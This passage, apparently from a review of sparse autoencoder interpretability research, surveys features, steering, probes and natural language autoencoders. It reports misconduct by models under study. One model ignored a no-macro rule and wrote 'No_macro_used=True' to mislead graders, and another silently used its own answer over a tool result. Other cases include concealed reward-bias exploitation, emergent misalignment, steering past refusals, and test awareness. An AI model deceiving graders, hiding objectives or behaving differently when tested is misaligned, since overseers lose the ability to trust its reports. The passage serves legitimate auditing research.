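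Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, independently reached a similar result a few weeks earlier. They studied small open-weight Pythia models, mainly the residual stream. In the early layers, their latents scored far higher than individual coordinates, random directions, or directions found by two older statistical methods. This lead shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last. They suggest that latents in later layers may be best described by their effect on the output, which the describing model was not shown.

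Their paper lists the first five latents of one dictionary, without hand-picking them, and the scores show that a fluent description can still predict a latent's activity poorly. "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55. "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means its predictions were slightly worse than chance.

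Predicting a value for every token is called simulation, and it is expensive. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) describes two cheaper tests. In detection, the scoring model uses the description to predict whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it predicts whether the latent fires on individual tokens, within passages where the latent does fire. Both scores give the probability that the scorer ranks a true case above a false one, so guessing gets 0.5. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found both tests at least five times cheaper than simulation. Fuzzing also agreed best with human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

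All these scores depend heavily on which passages the tester picks. Suppose a latent fires on one token in 10,000, and predictions based on its description are right for all of those tokens but wrong for 1% of the others. A test with 50 active and 50 inactive tokens would show an average of about one error every two tests. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the same predictions would identify all 100 active tokens but also flag 9,999 inactive ones, so 99% of the positive predictions would be wrong. Accuracy on ordinary text can also mislead, because predicting that a latent is inactive is nearly always right. When Bricken and colleagues reweighted their test to match ordinary text, the scores of many latents fell almost to zero. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* concludes that such testing choices dominate the variation in scores.

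A high score also doesn't show that a latent reflects anything the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues repeated the experiment on a copy of their model with shuffled weights. Latents from the shuffled copy had a higher median score than those from the original model, because many of them fired on one particular word.

### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was unclear whether these methods would work on a large model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling. They trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance.

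To measure specificity for concepts that no simple program can recognise, researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a latent's description fitted the text on which it fired, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clear match). It rated about 1,000 activations of each of four hand-picked latents. Strong activations nearly always matched the description. Weak ones tended to occur on related things, so a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge also fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. In a random sample, latents were also more specific than neurons.

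The team had no good way to measure sensitivity at scale, because it's hard to collect an unbiased sample of texts about a concept. As a basic check, they tested the Golden Gate latent on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the Golden Gate Bridge in several other languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek. It was the most active latent on every sentence. It also fired on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

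The same team narrowed down the description of another latent by testing it on different inputs. It fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program and on the same mistake in two other programming languages, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was not a general typo latent. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs, where nothing is misspelled. The team settled on "errors in code". Each test could have proved the current description wrong, which a longer list of top examples could not have done.

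The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the team found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often it occurred in the training text. The team estimated that finding a latent for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working latents. So the model may represent a worrying concept even if a search finds no latent for it.

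### The Golden Gate Bridge and other steering experiments

To test a latent's influence, Templeton and colleagues fixed its value at some number c on every token and let the model write. If f is the latent's normal value and d its direction, they replaced the activation x with

x′ = x + (c − f) d

This leaves everything else in x unchanged, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If they had used the SAE's reconstruction instead, its errors would also have affected the model, and nobody could have told the two effects apart.

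Setting the Golden Gate latent to ten times its highest observed value made the model describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. In May 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version steered this way, called Golden Gate Claude. Raising the code-error latent made the model report an error in a correct program, and lowering it made the model predict a faulty program's output as if the bug weren't there.

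These results are striking because the team had described the latents only from the texts that activate them. But the team usually had to set latents to values outside their normal range to get interesting effects. The team suspects this is because related latents normally fire together, while steering changes only one. When the team set a latent to around a hundred times its normal maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly.

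### Latents related to safety

Templeton and colleagues also looked for latents related to ways a model might cause harm. They found some for security flaws in code, flattery, deception, the pursuit of power, and biological weapons, and adjusting many of these changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. With a latent for flattering praise set to five times its maximum, Claude congratulated a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", whereas it normally pointed out that the saying was old. With a latent for scam emails set to ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email that it otherwise refused to write.

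"Scaling Monosemanticity" warns against reading much into the existence of features for treachery, flattery and dangerous AI. Any broad range of training text includes many stories about traitors, flatterers and killer robots, and a model needs some representation of them to predict such text. Representing lies, being able to lie and actually lying are also different things.

The activity of such a latent is just as ambiguous. When the team asked Claude about itself, one of the most active latents was for artificial intelligence that escapes human control and threatens humanity. The model might use the same latent to explain that it was trained to be harmless, so the activity doesn't show that it has such plans.

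Templeton and colleagues say they have not shown any of these latents to be useful for safety. They think it is more useful to study when the latents fire, for instance while someone is trying to get around the model's safeguards. The SAEs' training text also contained no conversations in the format Claude uses with customers, so the dictionaries may lack latents that matter mainly in those conversations.

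### SAEBench

Templeton and colleagues chose their SAE settings by the training loss, which they acknowledged was only a proxy for what they wanted. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tests how good such proxies are, using eight measures. Several of these use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples.

| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Core metrics | How sparse and how accurate the reconstruction is |
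| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model's description of a latent predicts where it fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether a handful of latents is enough to recognise a known concept |
| Feature absorption | How often a general latent stays silent because a more specific one has taken over its role |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents can change one fact about something, such as a city's country, without changing others |
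| Spurious correlation removal | Whether removing the latents for a misleading clue, such as gender, corrects a classifier that relied on it |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Whether removing the latents for one concept disrupts the probe for that concept and no other |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes chosen knowledge and leaves the rest |

Karvonen and colleagues applied these tests to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. As Barez and colleagues noted, SAEs with better sparsity and fidelity were not reliably more useful. The clearest example was Matryoshka SAEs, which scored slightly worse on the usual measures but were much better at keeping concepts separate. Their lead grew with the size of the dictionary.

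Most of these tests start with a concept the researchers chose in advance, so they show whether a dictionary contains what people expected to find. They show much less about how well it reveals concepts nobody thought to look for, and finding those is one of the main reasons to use an SAE.

### Correlation, prediction and cause

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) grade evidence by the claim it is meant to support. Selected top examples alone are weak evidence even for a description of a latent, because they were picked for activating it and show only a correlation. A label is better supported if it predicts activity on new texts, including texts where the latent should be inactive. The best-supported labels also predict activity correctly on near misses, such as the misspelled word in an English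 sentence.

Even a perfect prediction of when a latent fires doesn't show whether the latent affects the output. Templeton and colleagues had Claude complete a sentence whose answer was Sacramento, the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then removed each active latent in turn. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten whose removal affected the output most. The latent for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the top five by effect but only 70th by activity.

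Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) give a preliminary example with latents from a relative of the SAE. When a model answered a question about the colour of grass, two latents fired on the same token. The top examples for both were about the colour green, and both directly promoted words for green. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the second had no effect. The second fed into later latents for colour codes, and suppressing it changed the answer when the question was about the code for green.

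The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of similar-looking latents and asked it to guess which one in each group would change the model's answer. They scored its rankings from 0 (the right latent always first) to 1 (always last), so random guessing would average 0.5. It scored 0.457, hardly better than chance, when it saw only the top examples, and 0.355 when it also saw which output tokens and later latents each candidate promoted.

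Ablation and steering establish cause and effect, but only for the change the researcher made. The model might not work that way without the change. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a 2024 counterexample by Makelov and colleagues. In a simplified version, an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers don't use it. The second is always 0 in normal use, and changing it would change the verb, even though the model normally picks its verbs by some other route.

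A researcher now tests the diagonal direction (1, 1). A plural sentence has the activation (1, 0) and a singular one (−1, 0), so their projections onto the diagonal are 1 and −1. To give the plural sentence the singular value, the researcher moves its activation along the diagonal to (0, −1). The verb changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0. Without the edit, that coordinate is 0 for both sentences, and the model never uses it to choose the verb. The test therefore wrongly suggests that the model stores grammatical number along the diagonal and uses it to choose the verb.

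Ablation can also make a latent seem unimportant when the model normally uses it. If two parts of a model carry the same information, removing the latent from one of them may change nothing. For claims about how the model itself computes something, Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore also want tests of other routes the information could take, and of whether later steps depend on the latent as proposed.

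## What safety researchers do with the features, and how simpler tools compare

An SAE describes one activation at a time. To judge whether a model is safe, researchers also want to know how it gets from a question to an answer, what a round of training changed in it, and whether it has behaviors that nobody thought to test for. They have built several tools on SAEs to investigate these questions and have used some of them to examine models before release. But simpler methods often did better than SAEs when researchers compared them on the same task.

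### Transcoders and crosscoders

Suppose one SAE finds a latent for "Texas" in the residual stream before an MLP, and another finds a latent for "Austin" after it. Because the MLP is nonlinear, nobody can tell from its weights alone how much "Texas" contributes to "Austin". A transcoder replaces the MLP with something easier to follow. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output:

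MLP(x) ≈ W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The computation now passes through a small number of active latents. The text determines which latents are active, but the weight linking one latent to a later one along the residual stream is the same for every text.

A crosscoder learns one list of latents for several sets of activations, such as those from several layers. Each latent has a separate decoder direction for each layer, so a feature that stays in the residual stream for ten layers needs one latent rather than ten. Researchers can also fit a crosscoder to the same layer of two models, typically an original and its fine-tuned version (trained further on a smaller, specialised set of examples). If a latent's decoder direction is long in the fine-tuned model and almost zero in the original, fine-tuning may have added that feature. Researchers call such comparisons model diffing.

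### Attribution graphs

At Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, combined the two designs in a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

ŷ_ℓ = sum over all layers k up to ℓ of W_dec(k→ℓ) a_k

Here a_k is the list of latents that read at layer k, and ŷ_ℓ is the prediction for the MLP at layer ℓ. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents. When the team replaced every MLP in a smaller 18-layer model with the transcoder's predictions, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. The test set left out the easiest prompts.

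To study one particular answer, the team corrects these errors. For that prompt, it adds back whatever the transcoder misses at each layer. It also freezes the attention patterns, which determine how much each position takes from the others. The result gives exactly the original model's output on that prompt, and each latent's pre-activation becomes a simple sum of contributions:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

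If a latent has an activation of 2 and its weight to a later latent is 0.6, it contributes 1.2 to that latent. An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, with a node for each active latent, input token, leftover error and likely output token, and an arrow for each contribution. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program prunes the graph. Pruning typically removes nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth.

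In one example, the model had to complete "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and correctly wrote "DAG". The graph contained a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through latents that promote the word's first letter in the right position, and then through latents that promote "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues think it mainly affects where the model attends, which the method doesn't explain because it freezes attention.

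A graph could be wrong about the original model even though the outputs match, because the transcoder may compute them differently. To test this, the team changed the strength of individual features in the original model, and later features and the output mostly changed as the graph predicted. Anthropic's researchers estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes.

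### A model with a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find an objective that a model was trained to hide. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study supposedly listed 52 biases of reward models, the models that score a language model's answers during training. According to the documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

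Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and adversarial prompts. The fourth team could only prompt the model and read its replies, and it failed. It lacked the training data as well as the weights, so its failure doesn't show that the other teams needed SAEs. Marks later acknowledged that semantic search, which finds documents by meaning and needs no access to the model's activations, was a good baseline in this game.

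### Persona features

SAEs had a clearer success at OpenAI, where researchers knew that a model misbehaved but not why. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, fine-tuned to write insecure code, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When a user needed money quickly, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

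To find the cause, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, which they had trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o with ordinary pre-training text. They proceeded as follows:

1. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents whose average activity rose most.
2. They steered the original model with each of these latents, and kept those that made it most misaligned without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.
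3. They checked that steering in the opposite direction made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.
4. They read the texts that activated the remaining ten latents most strongly.

The most influential latent, number 10, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chat data, it was active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that tell the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" latent. Many of the other nine related to sarcasm or satire, including one for satirical bad advice.

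This suggests why the misbehaviour spreads. In pre-training, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they make bad advice more likely, but they also do many other bad things. The steering results support this account, though Wang and colleagues say they don't yet understand how the latents work together to produce particular behaviours.

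The toxic persona latent also gave an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the latent became noticeably more active once 5% of the examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. The score rose above zero only when somewhere between 25% and 75% were bad, depending on the subject. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

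Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods for finding directions, but they also list reasons why the case was easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, a grader could easily detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be one of the largest changes inside the model. When they ranked latents by their activity on the fine-tuning data alone, without the 44 test questions, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But they used the known misbehaviour to work out which latents mattered.

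The result also holds outside OpenAI. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. When they steered an aligned model with just one of these features, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. Steering could also bring a misaligned model almost back to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the origin of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

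But steering isn't necessarily a good way to make a model safer. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that strengthening refusal features made a model harder to jailbreak but also worse at many ordinary tasks, even on harmless inputs.

### Reading long transcripts

By 2026 Anthropic was using SAE latents in the safety tests it runs before releasing a model. Its researchers typically start from a conversation where the model did something worrying and look for latents that might explain it, such as those for distress or for being tested. They can then use those latents to monitor other conversations.

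Anthropic reports that even a short transcript produces thousands of latent activations, many of them about syntax or exact wording rather than anything relevant to safety. When researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6 for its system card (the developer's report on how it tested a model), they used contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant latents but still found the work unwieldy.

Researchers have tried averaging the residual stream over each conversation turn and training an SAE on the averages. If 50 latents are active on each token, a 300-token reply produces 15,000 activations with an ordinary SAE and 50 with a turn-averaged one. In one test, a model gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The top latents of the ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the top turn-averaged latent was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A judging model rated the turn-averaged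 descriptions better 77% of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74% of the time using those descriptions, compared with 95% using the ordinary ones, which often give away specific words.

### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

These uses show that SAEs can help, but they don't show that SAEs help more than simpler tools would. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already be useful for some simpler practical task.

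They chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, which learns one weight for each number in the activation. A probe that has learned an accidental pattern in its training data can perform well on similar examples and fail on others. The team expected SAEs to do better because a probe that uses only a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity to learn such patterns.

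They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. Some of the harmful prompts were disguised with jailbreaks, and some prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. They then tested the probes on about 3,900 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

On the new prompts, the linear probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. No single latent was accurate enough even on the training data. Probes with about 20 latents did well on prompts like those in training but clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. The team had started with SAEs from Gemma Scope, DeepMind's public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Training these further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

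One cause was that the SAE lost relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, the probe's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect, fell by only 0.002 on familiar prompts but by 0.048 on new ones. They also considered that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, or that the dictionary might include accidental features as readily as meaningful ones.

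SAEs did help the team repair its data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts activated on question marks. The harmless set contained questions, while the harmful set contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other differences of its kind before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

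Smith and colleagues decided to deprioritise basic SAE research and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. They still expected SAEs to remain helpful for exploring unexplained behaviour. They also said that the harmful-intent result alone would not have changed their plans. Other groups had found similar results at about the same time.

### Probes on 113 datasets

One of these groups, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), tested whether the problem was specific to harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They simulated a practitioner who tries several kinds of probe, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and measures it on separate test data. They then compared the results with and without SAE probes among the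 options.

With plenty of clean data, the first practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and got slightly worse average results. SAE probes sometimes did better on the validation data but not on the test data. A researcher who reported only the tasks where SAEs did better could therefore easily have made them look useful.

Kantamneni and colleagues had expected SAEs to help more when data was poor. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one answer much rarer than the other, and randomly mislabeled up to half of the training examples. SAE probes did not help on average in any of these conditions. SAE probes also often did worse than ordinary probes when the test examples differed from the training data, for instance by being in another language.

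The team could at least see why some of the SAE probes failed. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a latent for scientific equipment. When a language model ranked the latents by relevance and the team kept only the top one, the probe did better on the new examples. SAEs also exposed errors in some of the datasets, but the team could also find such errors with ordinary probes, by reading the texts that activated them most strongly. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels describe these results as substantially more negative than their earlier ones.

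### Steering with 500 concepts

Steering might have suited SAEs better, since it depends on a latent's effect rather than on how well it detects a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen ways to make Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. It took 500 concepts for each layer from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that supposedly matched it.

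A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction, and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero. An answer that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" therefore scores zero, however well it expresses the concept.

The simplest alternative based on activations was difference-in-means. It averages the activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that don't, and uses the difference to steer the model. Another, ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering. LoRA and LoReFT are fine-tuning methods that train only a small number of parameters. All four methods need examples of the concept, but a language model can write these cheaply.

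| Method | Score at layer 20 | Score at layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as tested by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, as tested by Arad and colleagues, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, as tested by Arad and colleagues, selected latents | 0.546 | 0.470 |

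The scores are for Gemma 2 9B. SAEs also lost to difference-in-means at detecting the concepts.

The last two rows of the table come from a reply by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, which argued that Wu and colleagues had used the wrong latents. The usual labels describe the text that activates a latent, which may have little to do with its effect on the output. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", but strengthening it either had no apparent effect or produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". But strengthening a latent for "hair" in layer 22 produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

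They found a quick way to identify latents of the second kind. They give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and strongly amplify the latent. They then look at the tokens that the latent's decoder direction should promote and take the one that the model now ranks highest:

output score ≈ (1 − rank of the token / vocabulary size) × probability of the token

The "hair" latent scored 0.81 and the "primary" latent 0.000005. High scores were common only in the last third of the layers.

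Arad and colleagues report that this selection makes SAE steering two to three times as good, but they are comparing their results with those of Wu and colleagues, and their own scores were already higher before selection. Within their own experiments, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. Selection also discards latents, so concepts whose latents fail the test drop out of the average, while the other methods were scored on all 500 concepts. The reply shows that some latents steer well and that researchers can find them with little effort, but not that an SAE can supply a good latent for any concept someone might want, and simply asking the model still worked about twice as well.

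Later papers also attribute poor SAE steering to the choice of latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the latents whose activity is most strongly associated with a behaviour are often not the best for steering it. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) brought SAEs close to LoRA's score on the same benchmark by using labelled examples to select and name the latents. But a researcher with labelled examples could also use difference-in-means or LoRA, which don't require an SAE.

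### Known concepts and unknown ones

Marks objected to DeepMind's choice of test. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on new data. The experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few understandable concepts, which might be false however good the dictionary is. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the DeepMind post, replied that the size of the gap still counted against SAEs. Either they had failed to find the concept of harmful intent, or the model had no such concept. He added that most of the impressive uses of SAEs were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

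This pattern is to be expected, because someone with labelled examples of harmful prompts already knows what to look for, and a linear probe can use any direction in the activation to find it. An SAE's directions are set before anyone decides what to look for, and it also loses some information. Its advantage is that researchers can use it to find things they weren't looking for. Nobody at OpenAI had labelled examples of a "toxic persona" before finding one with an SAE, and DeepMind's team hadn't thought to check for question marks.

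Marks sees another use when researchers know about a problem but lack the data to train it away. Suppose a classifier relies on gender to guess people's professions from their biographies, and every nurse in its training data is a woman and every professor a man. No labelled example separates gender from profession, but a researcher can still read the labels of the latents, find those for gender and remove them. Marks and colleagues did this in 2024. Deleting gendered words from the text later proved to work well too, so the example was easier than it had seemed, but Marks thinks the argument still holds for harder cases.

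### Describing activations in words

If SAEs are mainly good for discovery, they should be compared with other tools that need no labels. Anthropic introduced one in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders*. Its stated motive was that trained researchers still have to interpret the output of SAEs and attribution graphs.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a piece of ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives the activation h in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs, z. The other, the reconstructor, sees only this text and has to produce the original activation. Training reduces the same squared error as in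 an SAE:

loss = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Gradients can't pass through written words, so the verbaliser is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the descriptions that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This loss doesn't require the text to make sense to people. In early experiments, some verbalisers wrote gibberish that the reconstructor could still decode. The team therefore first trained both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and after that the descriptions stayed readable. Translating them into French or shuffling their paragraphs made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the descriptions probably don't contain much of a hidden code. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

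Anthropic used NLAs when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLAs' descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English while their answers were still in the original language.

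In another case, Claude had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had used an answer it worked out in advance. The team checked this with an attribution graph, in which a feature for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

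The team also looked for signs that Claude represented a situation as a test without saying so, since a model may behave better when it is being tested. They read descriptions for 50 random tokens in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test. In ordinary coding sessions, they counted 2 of 50 transcripts, both of which were about designing tests. The rate was above 5% in 10 of 16 safety and ability tests, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never mentioned being tested. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the rate generally fell or stayed the same. This is only a rough measure. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the rate was lower than the share of transcripts in which Claude openly mentioned a test.

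For the system card of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined a task in which the model was told not to use macros. The model used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The descriptions presented this as a way to mislead whoever graded the work.

An NLA can express a whole thought, such as a guess about the user's native language, while an SAE can only give a weighted list of entries from a fixed dictionary. But because an NLA writes free-form text, its descriptions often include false details about the input, such as a quotation that isn't there. General themes are more reliable, and so are claims that recur over several tokens. An SAE latent is a simple function of the activation, so a researcher can see exactly what made it active, but nobody can trace a sentence in an NLA's description back to part of the activation. An NLA also writes about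 500 tokens for every activation it describes, which takes too much compute to do for every token during a model's training. Running SAEs on every token might be feasible.

### The auditing game with AI investigators

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then compared the two tools on the model with the hidden objective. The investigator was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the model and, depending on the experiment, use an SAE or an NLA, or search the training data. The researchers trained the SAE and the NLA on general text without the invented Oxford documents. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models.

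With the NLA, agents could do this even without access to the training data. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found descriptions that connected this to known reward-model biases. The SAE did not reliably help in any of the experiments. It had latents for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that explained them. An earlier Anthropic study found that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents.

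This is evidence against SAEs on a discovery task, where they should have been strongest, but the comparison favours the NLA in one respect. Its two halves began as copies of the model under investigation, so they already contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study, while the SAE was trained from scratch. NLAs trained on a later layer described individual habits but not the underlying idea. When the agent could search only the pre-training text, which contained the invented documents, it usually searched for "reward model" and found them almost at once, with or without the NLA.

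## Where a learned dictionary departs from the model

A missing latent, as in the auditing game, is one way a dictionary can differ from what the model represents. The dictionary can also split a concept into pieces, absorb part of it into another latent, or give it directions that change between training runs. Some of these differences are training faults, but others suggest that there may be no single correct list of features.

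### Splitting one concept into many

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a latent for a broad concept often splits into several narrower ones. This can be an improvement. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that fires on both senses of "bank" and splits into "investment bank" and "river bank". But they add that a split can produce latents that only detect a particular word, whatever it means.

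Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting with a concept that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. In one of the Gemma Scope SAEs, the letter L had two latents, one for words starting with "l" and one for words starting with "L". To detect splits, the researchers trained a probe on the best latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever adding a latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier is both specific and sensitive. Sparser SAEs split letters more often.

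Splitting does little harm as long as researchers find all the pieces. But a researcher who finds only one and switches it off may wrongly conclude that the concept is gone.

### Absorption

Absorption is harder to notice, because the general latent still exists and its top examples look right. In another Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 fired on most words starting with S but not on "short". The model could still name the first letter of "short", and a linear probe could detect it in the activation.

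A different latent, number 1085, fired on "short" and its variants. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's "starts with S" direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) That was about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's answer for "short". When the team first removed the part of latent 1085 along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

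To see why training produces this, let p be the direction for "starts with S" and c the direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is p for an ordinary S word and p + c for "short". Two dictionaries can describe these activations:

| Dictionary | Latent 1 reads | Latent 1 writes | Latent 2 reads | Latent 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | p | p | c | c |
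| Absorbing | p − c | p | c | p + c |

For an ordinary S word, latent 1 is 1 and latent 2 is 0 in both dictionaries. For "short", both latents are 1 in the separate dictionary. In the absorbing dictionary, latent 1 is (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0, and latent 2 alone produces p + c. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the sum in the L1 penalty is 2 for the separate dictionary and 1 for the absorbing one.

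Chanin and colleagues also proved that a smooth path leads from one dictionary to the other. If latent 2 has absorbed a fraction δ of p, the average sum of the two latent values is

q(2 − δ) + r

where q is the share of tokens with both features and r the share with only the general one. With q = 0.05 and r = 0.20, the sum falls steadily from 0.30 to 0.25 as δ goes from 0 to 1, and the reconstruction stays perfect throughout. Gradient descent therefore has a slope to follow all the way to full absorption. (The proof lets latent 2's decoder column grow longer. If training holds the column at length 1, latent 2 has to fire at about 1.41 to write p + c, which is still less than 2.)

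TopK and BatchTopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but they absorb features too. If the general latent doesn't have to fire on "short", another latent can take its place among the k active latents and reduce the reconstruction error.

The team confirmed the cause on artificial data with four features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, the SAE absorbed it exactly as in the table. The effect was weaker when the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time. The general latent then still fired when both were present, but at 0.67 instead of 1.

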